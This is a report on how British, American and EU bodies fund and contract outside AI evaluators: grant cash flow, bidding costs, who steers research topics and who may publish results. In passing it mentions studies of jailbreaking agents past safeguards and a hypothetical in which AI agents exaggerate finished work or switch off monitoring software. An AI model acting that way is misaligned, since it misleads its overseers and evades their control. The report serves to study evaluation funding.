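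But outside evaluators may not get much of this work. The formal process covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not create the same demand for biologists or chemists. It is also classified, which favours government staff and contractors with security clearances. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have the lead roles, and NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult.

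Trump's order does not provide for paying outside testers or set aside any new money. Agencies have to carry it out with whatever funds Congress gives them. The only grants it mentions are from existing programmes that might support people who use AI to find software vulnerabilities, which is a different job from testing what a model can do. The NSA could still hire evaluators from its own budget, and those contracts might never appear in public records.

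An evaluator could also become a trusted partner and get early access to a model. But the purpose of this access under the order is to promote "secure innovation" and help protect critical infrastructure, so the government may prefer companies that defend power grids or banks. An evaluator with access would not have to negotiate with each developer, but it would still need funding for the testing.

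### What the government has not disclosed

The administration finished the framework at the end of July 2026 and went through it with AI companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor found that people in the industry worried that firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

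Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but leaves out open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). If open models are excluded, testing them remains part of CAISI's ordinary work, and CAISI still needs somewhere to run the tests.

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued. In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the two schemes. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*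 (2026) gives these details, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

The government withheld the seven-page framework, citing exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged communications within government. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether any evaluator is a trusted partner. Even if Protect Democracy had received everything it asked for, they might not have learned whether the government pays outside testers, because none of the four categories in its request specifically covers payments.

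CAISI's own results have also become harder to see. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. The centre has since published assessments of Z.ai's models, so either the pause has ended or it does not apply to models that are already public.

Control of the centre is also moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's procurement staff ran CAISI's known competitions and published the award notice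 for the biology agreements. If the White House or the NSA takes over more of the testing, less of the spending may appear in public records.

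## Can an evaluator live on this money?

The specialist evaluators that publish accounts live mainly on donations. In 2024, METR, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Rethink Priorities had a combined income of $65.9 million, of which only $2.7 million (4%) came from selling services to governments or anyone else. All four have since won government contracts, but only Rethink Priorities has won one that could pay for a large part of its work.

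### Public money in evaluators' accounts

American non-profits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which separates contributions (donations and grants) from income for services. Government contracts normally count as services, so the services figure is a rough upper limit on an evaluator's income from them. Rethink Priorities makes a similar split in its audited accounts.

| Evaluator | Total income, 2024 | Income from services | Share | Spending, 2024 |
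|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | $0 | 0% | $8.2 million |
| FAR.AI | $24.3 million | $429,000 | 1.8% | $8.6 million |
| SecureBio | $7.3 million | $326,000 | 4.5% | $4.3 million |
| Rethink Priorities | $20.6 million | $1.9 million | 9.3% | $20.4 million |

METR's figures come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of its tax return. Contributions made up 99.7% of its income. METR names AISI among its donors but doesn't give an amount, so how much of its income is public money is unknown. METR also shares an EU contract with EquiStamp and Epoch AI. The whole loss-of-control lot is worth roughly $700,000 a year over three years, or 5% of METR's 2024 income. An even split would make METR's part less than 2% of that income.

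FAR.AI earned more from its investments in 2024 ($610,000) than from its services, according to Siviq, a website that copies tax filings. FAR.AI reported all $23.3 million of its contributions on a line that excludes government grants, so it seems to have received none that year. *We are committed to transparency*, a FAR.AI page, links to the original return.

FAR.AI's income was almost three times its spending. A non-profit may count a large grant as income in the year a donor promises it, even if the money has to last for several years, so spending is often the better measure. If FAR.AI took 40% of the EU's CBRN lot, as in the invented split above, it would get about $280,000 a year, or 3% of what it spent in 2024. FAR.AI also offers discounts to public bodies and sometimes works for them for free, and in those cases its donors pay for part of the government's testing.

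SecureBio's service income rose from $18,529 in 2023 to $326,249 in 2024, and it reported no government grants in either year (Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, also a copy of a tax return). Its first order from NIST, in October 2025, was worth about 8% of its 2024 spending. A fifth of the EU's CBRN budget would add another 3% of that spending each year.

Rethink Priorities is harder to classify because it does much more than evaluate AI, including research on animal welfare and global health. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) combines figures for the American parent and Rethink Priorities UK, which the parent set up in 2023 to employ British staff. The report does not state the UK company's income or separate government customers from the non-profits that commission research from the group.

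The £5 million contract that Rethink Priorities UK signed in July 2025 is worth about $6.7 million, three and a half times the group's service income for 2024. It is also close to the $7.5 million core budget for 2026 in Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025). DSIT did not publish the contract's length, but if it runs for two years, it would bring in $3.3 million a year, equal to 16% of the group's total income for 2024.

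Some of that money may go to other organisations. Rethink Priorities is a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that holds money and does paperwork for smaller projects. At the end of 2024, it held $1.9 million for Apollo Research and $1.4 million for Epoch AI. A sponsor can sign a contract for work that one of its projects will do, and the award notice would then name only the sponsor. DSIT's notice doesn't show whether that happened here.

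Apollo Research's public income is unknown for the same reason. The $1.9 million was the balance in its account, not its income for the year. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts. Epoch AI's *support us* lists DSIT and Google as examples of its clients but does not give the amounts.

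Private companies may depend on governments much more than these non-profits do, but Gray Swan and Pattern Labs do not have to publish accounts in the United States. Pattern Labs' two contracts with DSIT in 2024 and 2025 came to £918,875 over nine months. If each employee cost £150,000 a year including overheads, that could support a small firm of about eight people for those nine months.

### How private funding compares

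One round of donations can be larger than everything AISI has spent on outside evaluators. FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. AISI's contracts with all evaluators and risk researchers since 2024 total £13.4 million, or about $18 million.

The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders set up in late 2023, is smaller, with a little over $10 million in total. In its second round, it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The average was at least $450,000 per project, more than SecureBio's first order from NIST. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio all received grants.

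Private money has its own risks. The Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group behind the fund, took over and said it would spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects. But donors often pay before the work starts, which makes their money easier to live on than a government grant of the same size.

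### Short contracts and the end of March

Many of AISI's contracts are shorter than the time it takes to hire and train someone. The first direct awards ran for about eight weeks, and several later contracts lasted three to six months. An evaluator that hires for such a short contract has to find more work almost immediately or lay people off.

An evaluator can use its profit to pay staff between contracts, but the money doesn't last long. Suppose its team costs £50,000 a month and it charges £60,000 a month. A five-month contract would leave it with £50,000, enough to keep the team for one month without work. A three-year contract on the same terms would leave it with £360,000, enough for about seven months.

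Some of these gaps are predictable because the government's financial year ends on 31 March, and departments can usually carry only limited unspent money into the next one. Smarter Society's contract ended on 31 March 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). DSIT's contract with Mila, the Canadian institute that employs the writers of the International AI Safety Report, was due to end on 31 March 2026.

When the end date is fixed, a delay in signing leaves less time for the work. If a five-month contract starts six weeks late, the evaluator has to do the same work in three and a half months or agree to do less. And if several contracts end on 31 March, an evaluator may have no public income in April while AISI arranges the next round. AISI can avoid this gap by letting contracts run past the end of the financial year, as it did with RAND Europe's, which ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026 (Contracts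 Finder, 2026).

### A £200,000 grant, month by month

AISI's grants for the Alignment Project create a different problem, because the recipient has to spend its own money first. DSIT's sample contract for projects it funds, the *Grant Funding Agreement*, allows a recipient to claim each month's costs only after it has paid them and done the work. The recipient must claim by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, but the agreement sets no deadline for approval.

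For example, an evaluator might have a £200,000 project that runs from 1 July to 31 December and costs £33,333 a month, mostly in wages due on the last day of the month. The evaluator claims July's costs on 14 August. If DSIT takes a week to approve the claim and the full 30 days to pay, the money arrives on 20 September, almost 12 weeks after the project began. By then the evaluator has also paid August's wages.

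The table shows how much of its own money the evaluator has tied up in the project at the end of each month. The last column shows what that amount would be if DSIT paid the whole grant at the end of the project.

| End of month | Spent so far | Received so far | Shortfall with monthly claims | Shortfall with payment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | £33,000 | £0 | £33,000 | £33,000 |
| August | £67,000 | £0 | £67,000 | £67,000 |
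| September | £100,000 | £33,000 | £67,000 | £100,000 |
| October | £133,000 | £67,000 | £67,000 | £133,000 |
| November | £167,000 | £100,000 | £67,000 | £167,000 |
| December | £200,000 | £133,000 | £67,000 | £200,000 |
| January | £200,000 | £167,000 | £33,000 | £200,000 |
| February | £200,000 | £200,000 | £0 | £0 |

With monthly claims, the evaluator needs £67,000 of its own money, a third of the grant. If DSIT took six weeks to approve each claim instead of one, the evaluator would need £100,000. DSIT can also refuse a claim that is late, incomplete or missing receipts, so a bookkeeping mistake could cost a small team a month's wages.

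The Challenge Fund first planned to pay recipients only when they finished. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since switched to monthly payments in arrears to ease cash flow, especially for smaller organisations. In the example, this cuts the savings an evaluator needs from £200,000 to £67,000. The evaluator still needs savings because AISI pays nothing in advance.

Borrowing the money would be fairly cheap. At 10% interest, the loan would cost about £2,800 if the evaluator claims monthly and £7,000 if it is paid at the end. Finding a lender would be harder. A young non-profit may have nothing to offer as security, and it needs DSIT's written consent to borrow in connection with the grant.

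The grant also doesn't cover buying equipment such as computers, or depreciation on equipment the evaluator already owns, unless DSIT agrees to fund capital spending. Foreign recipients normally need a British bank account. If DSIT chooses to pay them in another currency, they bear the bank charges and manage the exchange-rate risk.

Large non-profits can cope with all this because donors have already given them reserves. Rethink Priorities aims to keep at least six months of budgeted spending in its main account, and had $12.4 million available for general costs at the end of 2024. The £67,000 in the example is less than 1% of that. Some of its customers also pay deposits, and at the end of 2023 it held $705,000 for work it had not yet finished. A start-up without donors or deposits might have to turn down the same grant.

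### Ending a grant early

Either side can end DSIT's sample grant agreement for the Alignment Project with 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. DSIT shortened this from the three months in the standard terms. It can also change the size of the grant with reasonable notice, and it reviews each project every month.

Suppose DSIT gives notice on 1 October and the evaluator's staff have three-month notice periods. The grant ends in mid-November, but the wages continue until the end of December. In the example above, those seven weeks would cost about £54,000 if all the spending were on wages. The agreement rules out any payment for the cost of ending people's employment.

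An evaluator can protect itself by hiring people on short notice periods or using freelancers, but they may then leave for better jobs halfway through the project. It could also move staff to other work if it has any, which again favours organisations with several sources of income. DSIT may not often use its right to end a grant, and there are no public figures on how many it has ended early.

### The cost of bidding

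An evaluator also has to pay for the bids it loses. DSIT received 18 bids for its £5 million contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities. If each bid took 25 days of work at £800 a day, it would have cost £20,000. The 18 bidders would have spent £360,000 in total, including £340,000 spent by the 17 that lost.

If all bidders were equally likely to win, each had a 5.6% chance. To justify the cost of bidding, a bidder would then need to expect a profit of at least £360,000 from the contract, or 7.2% of its value. At DSIT's original estimate of £2.5 million, the same profit would be 14.4%. A non-profit that charges only its costs would lose money on average, but it might bid anyway because it wants to do the work.

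Bidders' chances are never really equal. A bidder with a one-in-three chance needs a profit of only £60,000 to justify spending the same £20,000 on a bid. But a newcomer can't easily tell how good its chances are, and it may run out of money before it finds out. An evaluator that makes ten such bids, each with a one-in-18 chance, would spend £200,000 and still have a 56% chance of winning none of them.

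Large firms can take these risks more easily. Deloitte employs professional bid writers and can reuse the policies, certificates and case studies that public buyers ask for. It can also spread the cost of lost bids across thousands of other jobs. Members of a consortium can share the cost of a bid. If the six organisations in FAR.AI's group had split a £20,000 bid equally, each would have paid about £3,300, though they would also have had to agree on who would do what.

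A fiscal sponsor gives a small team some of the same advantages. The sponsor supplies audited accounts, insurance, staff contracts and a record of finished projects, so the team can bid without building these up first. Rethink Priorities gave administrative and strategic support to nine early-stage projects in 2025, including Apollo Research. Sponsors usually take a percentage of a project's income.

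Most of the 18 bidders were small or medium-sized, and DSIT recorded the winner, Rethink Priorities UK, as small or medium-sized too. But Rethink Priorities UK belongs to a group with an income of $20 million, so its win is weak evidence that a truly small evaluator could have got the contract.

Some competitions offer much better odds. DSIT received only two bids for its £5 million contract to recruit study participants (Find Tender's *AI Security Institute*). Few companies can supply thousands of participants, whereas many can offer to do research on hacking.

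Grant applications can take less work because most applicants don't have to write a full proposal. The Challenge Fund starts with a short expression of interest. AISI aims to decide on these within four weeks, then spends about two weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their plans. It allows four more weeks for a decision and another four between signing the agreement and starting work. If every stage takes the full time allowed, an applicant waits at least 14 weeks to start. If the first payment comes 12 weeks later, as in the example, the applicant needs to support itself for half a year.

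Under DSIT's sample agreement, the recipient of a research grant can use some of the money to develop proposals for further research grants, but not to petition for more funding. An evaluator that wins a contract has to recover the cost of its bids through its prices, so DSIT probably pays for some of the lost bids as well.

### Steadier public income

The EU contracts avoid several of these problems. A three-year contract lets an evaluator hire permanent staff, and the AI Office's contractors know roughly what they have to deliver until 2028. A team that pays £20,000 to win one three-year contract also spends much less on bidding than a team that has to win six contracts of six months each. But the EU contracts are small, and FAR.AI's whole group could pay only a few people from its lot.

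Repeat business can also turn short contracts into a fairly steady income. DSIT gave Rethink Priorities a direct award in early 2024, in addition to the nine listed above. In September 2024, DSIT ordered private hacking tests from the American parent under *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024). The £5 million contract with the UK company followed in July 2025. Pattern Labs, Gray Swan and Prolific also won further work. But an evaluator can't count on repeat business when it takes its first contract. Ginkgo Bioworks and Trail of Bits, for example, do not appear among the later winners.

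Government work may also help an evaluator raise money elsewhere. FutureHouse and Faculty both had contracts with AISI before they received grants from the AI Safety Fund. A funder could reasonably take such a contract as a sign that experts had checked the evaluator's work, but the fund may just have wanted the same skills that AISI did. The largest non-profits often raise donations first. METR and FAR.AI had raised millions of dollars from donors before they won their EU contracts.

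Apollo Research is seeking a different source of income. It says demand for its research and evaluations is growing too fast for it to meet as a non-profit, so it has raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents. It plans to sell first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents. It still expects philanthropy to pay for some of its research, and it did not mention government contracts in its plans for growth.

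## Who decides what a funded evaluator studies?

The government body that pays usually chooses the subject, and the evaluator has more say over the methods. AISI's sample grant agreement lets the government change a project partway through without the recipient's consent. But there is little sign that public money has moved specialist evaluators onto new subjects, mainly because governments have bought tests in areas where those evaluators already worked.

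### Before the work starts

Funders exert most of their influence over what is studied before anyone applies, when they decide which subjects a call for grants or a contract specification will cover. For its Systemic AI Safety Grants, AISI ruled out research on AI models themselves. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), the list of suggested topics for applicants, illustrates the rule with research on misinformation. A researcher could get a grant to study how to build people's trust in genuine digital content, but not to train a model to be more factual.

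Some calls are much narrower than others. For its 2024 bounty, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for tests of autonomous agents, gave entrants a written standard and template code to follow, and required scaffolds to work with Inspect. Entrants could still design their own tasks, and AISI offered to put people with similar ideas in touch.

The Challenge Fund was broader. The AI Security Institute (AISI) named four priority areas but also welcomed proposals on other subjects. It could still influence what people proposed. It arranged a webinar for June 2025 at which its research teams would explain which areas interested them most, and each shortlisted applicant revises the proposal with an AISI "research sponsor" before AISI decides whether to fund it.

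An applicant has a strong reason to accept the sponsor's suggestions. For example, a team might propose to test the safeguards of ten chatbots, and its sponsor might suggest testing three AI agents instead. That could improve the study, but it would also change what the study is about. AISI doesn't publish the drafts, so outsiders can't tell how much proposals change at this stage.

Challenge Fund applicants must also propose research that would not happen without the grant. This favours projects that change what a researcher does next. Meeting the condition does not prove that AISI chose the subject, because the researcher may have wanted to do the study for years and lacked the money.

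Contracts can leave a lot undecided too. In the notice for Pattern Labs' safeguards contract, DSIT listed only things the supplier "may produce". Pattern Labs had to work out the precise requirements with AISI's safeguards researchers at the start, then supply "a steady stream of relevant output". Weekly meetings over nine months gave AISI about 39 opportunities to redirect the work. The last three months were at AISI's option, so Pattern Labs also had a financial reason to stay close to what AISI wanted.

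The AI Office's contractors have an early say in what they test, because the European Commission asked them to develop the risk models in workshops with its staff.

### Changes during a grant

DSIT's sample agreement for the Alignment Project, in the version published by the AI Security Institute, lets DSIT change the funded activities, including their scope, by giving "reasonable written notice", and seems to require nothing more. The recipient "may not make any changes to the Funded Activities" and has to request a variation, which both sides must sign. DSIT can attach conditions before it agrees.

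Suppose an evaluator has a six-month grant from DSIT to test whether AI agents hide their mistakes from users. In the second month, it finds that agents rarely do this but often exaggerate how much work they have finished. It needs DSIT's signature before it can study exaggeration instead. If DSIT decides in the third month that it cares more about agents that switch off monitoring software, it can change the project by sending a notice. The evaluator can object, but the only sure way to avoid the change is to end the agreement and give up the rest of the money.

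DSIT can also steer the project through the monthly review, which compares it with performance measures that the two sides agreed at the start. After considering any comments from the recipient, DSIT can redefine the measures, require extra work to put problems right, or raise or cut the grant. If DSIT thinks the recipient is not making satisfactory progress towards the measures, including any it has redefined, it can suspend payment or demand money back. It must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problem it considers fixable.

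The grant manager is an AISI research lead. A research lead is more likely than an administrator to understand why an experiment needs to change, so a recipient may find it easy to get sensible changes approved. But a research lead is also more likely to have their own ideas about where the project should go.

These clauses give DSIT power over what the evaluator studies, but not over what it finds. There is no public record of DSIT using this power to change a project's subject. The sample is a template in which a staff member asks, in a margin comment, whether to change one of the clauses, so signed agreements may differ.

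### Other money for the same project

DSIT also has a say over who else pays for the project. The agreement defines "match funding" as third-party money towards costs that the grant doesn't cover. A recipient must tell DSIT the amount, purpose and source of any match funding it has applied for or plans to apply for. DSIT can refuse the funding "at its sole discretion", and the recipient then can't accept or use it.

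This rule could stop an evaluator from widening a project. Suppose DSIT pays for a study of how well agents write malicious code, and a foundation offers £50,000 to add a section on how the same agents affect programmers' jobs. If the new section is part of the funded project, DSIT can block it. The evaluator could still accept the £50,000 for a separate study with its own budget, because the rule doesn't cover the organisation's other work.

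Another clause does apply to money from outside the project. DSIT can treat it as a default if the recipient gets "any funding", whether or not it is for the same research, from an organisation whose activities are likely to bring the project or the department into disrepute. DSIT has to act reasonably in deciding this. An evaluator with a controversial donor would have to consider whether DSIT might object, because the evaluator could have to repay the whole grant.

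### AISI's change of name

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes. Kyle had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from".

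People disagreed about how much would change. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

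The calls for grants did change.

| Call | Main subjects | Research on AI models | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, October 2024 | Effects of AI on areas such as education, jobs, courts, media and transport | Out of scope | £4 million |
| Challenge Fund, March 2025 | Safeguards against misuse, control of AI systems, alignment, resilient infrastructure | Three of the four areas | £5 million |
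| Alignment Project, July 2025 | Preventing dangerous actions by AI systems | The whole programme | £15 million at launch |

In October 2024, the suggested topics included retraining workers, AI in schools, fair access to legal tools, and AI systems that reinforce society's biases in the emergency services. None of these is among the four priorities UKAuthority lists for the Challenge Fund. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* links the fund to the institute's "renewed security focus".

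The new calls suited evaluators better. A team that wanted to test a model's safeguards could not get a systemic grant in 2024, but it could apply to the Challenge Fund in March 2025 if it belonged to a university, research body or non-profit. Researchers who study AI's effects on work or education lost their most obvious source of money from AISI, because the planned second phase of systemic grants does not seem to have opened.

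The change of name explains only part of this. The three programmes had different purposes, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) went ahead with projects proposed before the change. *Strengthening AI Resilience*, which AISI published under its new name, includes 20 projects. At least seven are about protecting workers, combating misinformation or protecting privacy, and one of these is developing training on AI risks for union members.

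AISI's contracts changed much less than its grants, which supports Hogarth's account. A company that sold hacking tests to AISI in 2024 could sell it much the same thing in 2026. AISI's first direct awards, made a year before the name change, already covered biology, chemistry, hacking and safeguards. DSIT included criminal misuse in its plans for a supplier list in January 2025, a month before Kyle announced a team to work on it. AISI also kept buying research on society. Its £5 million contract with Prolific, signed six months after the name change, includes studies of how AI affects people.

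### New missions at CAISI

In the United States, new priorities reached unpaid partners first. In March 2025, NIST sent members of its AI consortium a new agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. NIST instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to a WIRED report republished as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. It also removed a reference to tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing the origin of content. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that the change raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape the way NIST studies and evaluates AI.

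NIST changed the terms again when it renamed the consortium in May 2026. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It is not clear whether METR, an original member, signed. A member that objects can leave without losing income, since NIST does not pay members, but it gives up its place in the groups that discuss how to test AI.

For paid suppliers, the bigger change came in June 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to assess "adversary" AI systems, including for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and foreign influence.

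CAISI's known purchases are biology tests and hacking tasks, which fit this list, although NIST had opened the competition for the biology tests before the change. No contract seems to have followed CAISI's March 2025 notice about whether models could sabotage AI development, deceive people or copy themselves. These risks are harder to call "demonstrable" because nobody has yet seen them cause large-scale harm. The new mission may be why no contract followed, but one notice is weak evidence, since CAISI has a small budget and agencies often drop plans at this early stage.

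CAISI's published tests have shifted more visibly. Before June 2025, they included a joint test of an unreleased model with the centre's British counterpart. NIST's list of the centre's news shows that it has since evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and two models from Z.ai. The list probably exaggerates the change, because anyone can test these Chinese models once their weights are public, whereas CAISI tests American models before release under voluntary agreements and may not publish the results.

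This doesn't necessarily require an outside evaluator to change subject. The same hacking tasks work equally well on American and Chinese models. Tests for backdoors or foreign propaganda would be a new subject for most evaluators, but CAISI is not known to have ordered any.

CAISI got its latest name after the September 2026 order on terminology, but its mission appears largely unchanged. NIST's description of the centre's work is almost the same as the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

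### Did evaluators change their subjects?

If public money steers evaluators, their published work should look different after they win it. METR and SecureBio show no obvious change of subject, and governments paid both for more of what they already did. By early 2024, METR's researchers had published tests of whether AI agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. METR won its share of the EU's loss-of-control work in late 2025. SecureBio released its Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, six months before its first order from NIST and before it began its biology work for the AI Office.

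Before starting the company, Gray Swan's founders helped write a well-known 2023 paper on attacks that make chatbots answer harmful requests. In June 2024, DSIT hired Gray Swan to measure, among other things, how easily attackers could get AI agents to ignore their safeguards. That October, researchers from Gray Swan and AISI published AgentHarm, a set of tests for whether agents will carry out harmful multi-step tasks.

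Gray Swan's researchers were already interested in agents when the contract began, as were many others in the field. That month, they published a method for defending models and reported results for agents as well as chatbots. DSIT may therefore have paid for AgentHarm, or made it appear sooner, without having prompted Gray Swan's move from chatbots to agents.

Rethink Priorities probably moved furthest, from subjects such as animal welfare to work for DSIT on hacking and autonomous AI. But a project it sponsors may be doing this work, in which case the people involved may have been working on AI all along. There is no sign that Rethink Priorities gave up its other subjects for it.

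These comparisons have serious limits. AISI and the AI Office keep many of their tests private, so an evaluator could spend most of its time on a new subject without publishing anything about it. Funders also choose suppliers who already know the subject, which makes their influence look smaller than it might if they chose at random. And published work doesn't show the projects an evaluator never started because it was busy with a contract.

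Changes across the whole field can instead make an award's effect look larger than it was. Suppose an evaluator published two reports on hacking out of ten in the year before an award, and six out of ten in the year after. If similar evaluators without government money went from two to five in the same period, the award would account for at most one of the four extra reports, and that one could easily be chance. A proper study would need many evaluators, and too few have public contracts to do it well.

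Research on other sciences gives a better idea of how targeted money affects what researchers study. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular subjects. He used the text of their earlier publications to estimate how far each subject was from a scientist's existing work. Scientists needed substantial expected funding to change direction even slightly, so the grants mainly attracted people who already worked on something similar.

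If evaluators behave like the biomedical scientists Myers studied, a £200,000 grant will mostly attract teams that already work on something close to its subject. But evaluators may be easier to redirect. Biomedical scientists may need new equipment and years of training to switch subjects, whereas a team that builds hacking tasks for AI agents can probably learn to build other kinds of task much faster.

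### How evaluators influence the funder

Evaluators also influence what governments buy. When AISI launched its bounty, it thanked METR for "guidance and help". It gave entrants examples of good work, including METR's tests of agents, Apollo Research's guide to evaluations, and papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI chose the subject of the bounty, but it took many of its ideas about how to test for autonomy from evaluators and AI developers.

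Applicants also proposed the ideas for the systemic grants, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) chose projects only from those ideas. Two of the aims in its *Systemic Safety Grants* were to "crowdsource ideas" about which problems AI would cause for society and to fund groups that the institute knew little about or had underestimated. AISI also thanked outside researchers for feedback and advice on the programme.

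Technopolis helped the EU's AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. The Code names four risks, which are also the subjects of four of the tender's lots, though Technopolis won a different lot. AISI has paid an evaluator, SaferAI, to review and criticise its methods of assessing risk.

This influence mostly belongs to organisations that are already well known. An institute with a few weeks to write a call will ask people whose work it has read. If METR's approach to testing autonomy becomes the standard AISI gives everyone else, a newcomer with a different approach has to persuade AISI that its method is sound before it can compete on quality or price. METR, meanwhile, can keep working on the same subjects and still match what the government wants to buy.

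## What may a funded evaluator publish?

An evaluator can publish most of its results without asking under a British grant, but under a British contract the government owns the results and the evaluator needs its consent. The EU's contracts work much like Britain's, while American contracts can be fairly open or completely closed, depending on which standard clause the agency picks. There is no publicly known case of AISI, CAISI or the AI Office stopping an outside evaluator from publishing, although NIST never released the report on a red-teaming exercise it ran with an outside evaluator in 2024.

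The table gives the usual terms, which individual agreements can change.

| Arrangement | Who owns the results | Can the evaluator publish without approval? | How it credits the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grant | The recipient | Yes, and it must try to | Acknowledges the funding |
| DSIT's sample grant agreement | The recipient | Yes, except for DSIT's own confidential information | DSIT's name and logo |
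| UK contract on standard terms | The government | No | Needs consent for any publicity |
| EU service contract | The EU | No | States that the EU paid and that the views are its own |
| US contract, general clause | The government can use them for any purpose | Usually | Acknowledgement and contract number |
| US contract, "special works" clause | The government can take the copyright | No | Needs permission to publish at all |
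| US CRADA | Usually whoever produced them | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

### British grants

Recipients of the AI Safety Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants own what they produce, but they must make "every reasonable effort" to share their findings with the public and must release any software as open source. A team that wants to keep a test private needs written agreement from UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body that helps run the programme.

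DSIT's sample agreement for the Alignment Project doesn't require anyone to publish. Recipients own their results and can spend some of the grant on publishing and publicising them if the grant manager considers it a research grant. Seminars, newsletters and science festivals are also allowable costs.

The recipient can publish the project's results because it owns them. The agreement's definition of confidential information would cover every result, since it includes anything "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities", but the recipient only has to protect confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning DSIT.

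Ownership is harder to settle when a result draws on both DSIT's material and the recipient's work. Suppose AISI gives a recipient an unpublished list of 50 ways to attack a chatbot. The recipient invents 20 more and measures how often all 70 work. DSIT owns the 50 attacks and the recipient owns the other 20. The success rates for the 50 are the recipient's own work, but they are "derived from" DSIT's list. The agreement treats derived information as confidential but doesn't settle who owns it. A careful recipient would ask before publishing those rates, or agree at the start how to report them.

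No clause in the agreement requires DSIT's approval before publication. The agreement defines "Publication" as any announcement, comment or publicity material about the project or DSIT, but never uses the term. The definition may be left over from a template with an approval clause. DSIT can add conditions to an individual grant, so a recipient should check whether its own version requires approval.

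DSIT also gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the recipient's material to support other projects. "Use" includes publishing it, selling it and licensing it to others. DSIT could therefore give an evaluator's secret test to a rival or put it online, though there is no sign that it has done either.

The licence may also be broader than DSIT intended. It covers all material that the recipient produces during the funding period and isn't limited to the funded project. If an evaluator wrote a test for another customer during that period, it would still own the test, but on a literal reading DSIT could use it too. This is probably a drafting mistake, and an evaluator with other customers would benefit from having it corrected before signing.

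Recipients have to acknowledge DSIT, usually with its name and logo, in anything they write about the project and in talks. DSIT can also publicise the project, using the recipient's application and progress reports. The progress reports are monthly, so DSIT could announce a result before the recipient has finished checking it.

### British contracts

Many of AISI's contracts use RM6200, the government's list of AI suppliers. The list is open until February 2029, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by the Government Commercial Agency (GCA), formerly the Crown Commercial Service. Each contract consists of standard Core Terms and an order form, which can contain special terms.

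Under Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2021), the buyer owns any new intellectual property. The supplier can use it only to do the job, and only until the contract ends. The supplier keeps the intellectual property it already owned but gives the buyer a permanent licence to use it with the new work.

For example, an evaluator might have a 300-question test and write 100 more questions for AISI. The evaluator still owns the original 300 and can sell them to anyone. AISI can use all 400 and can pass them to a supplier that takes over the work. The evaluator can't use the 100 new questions for another customer, even years later.

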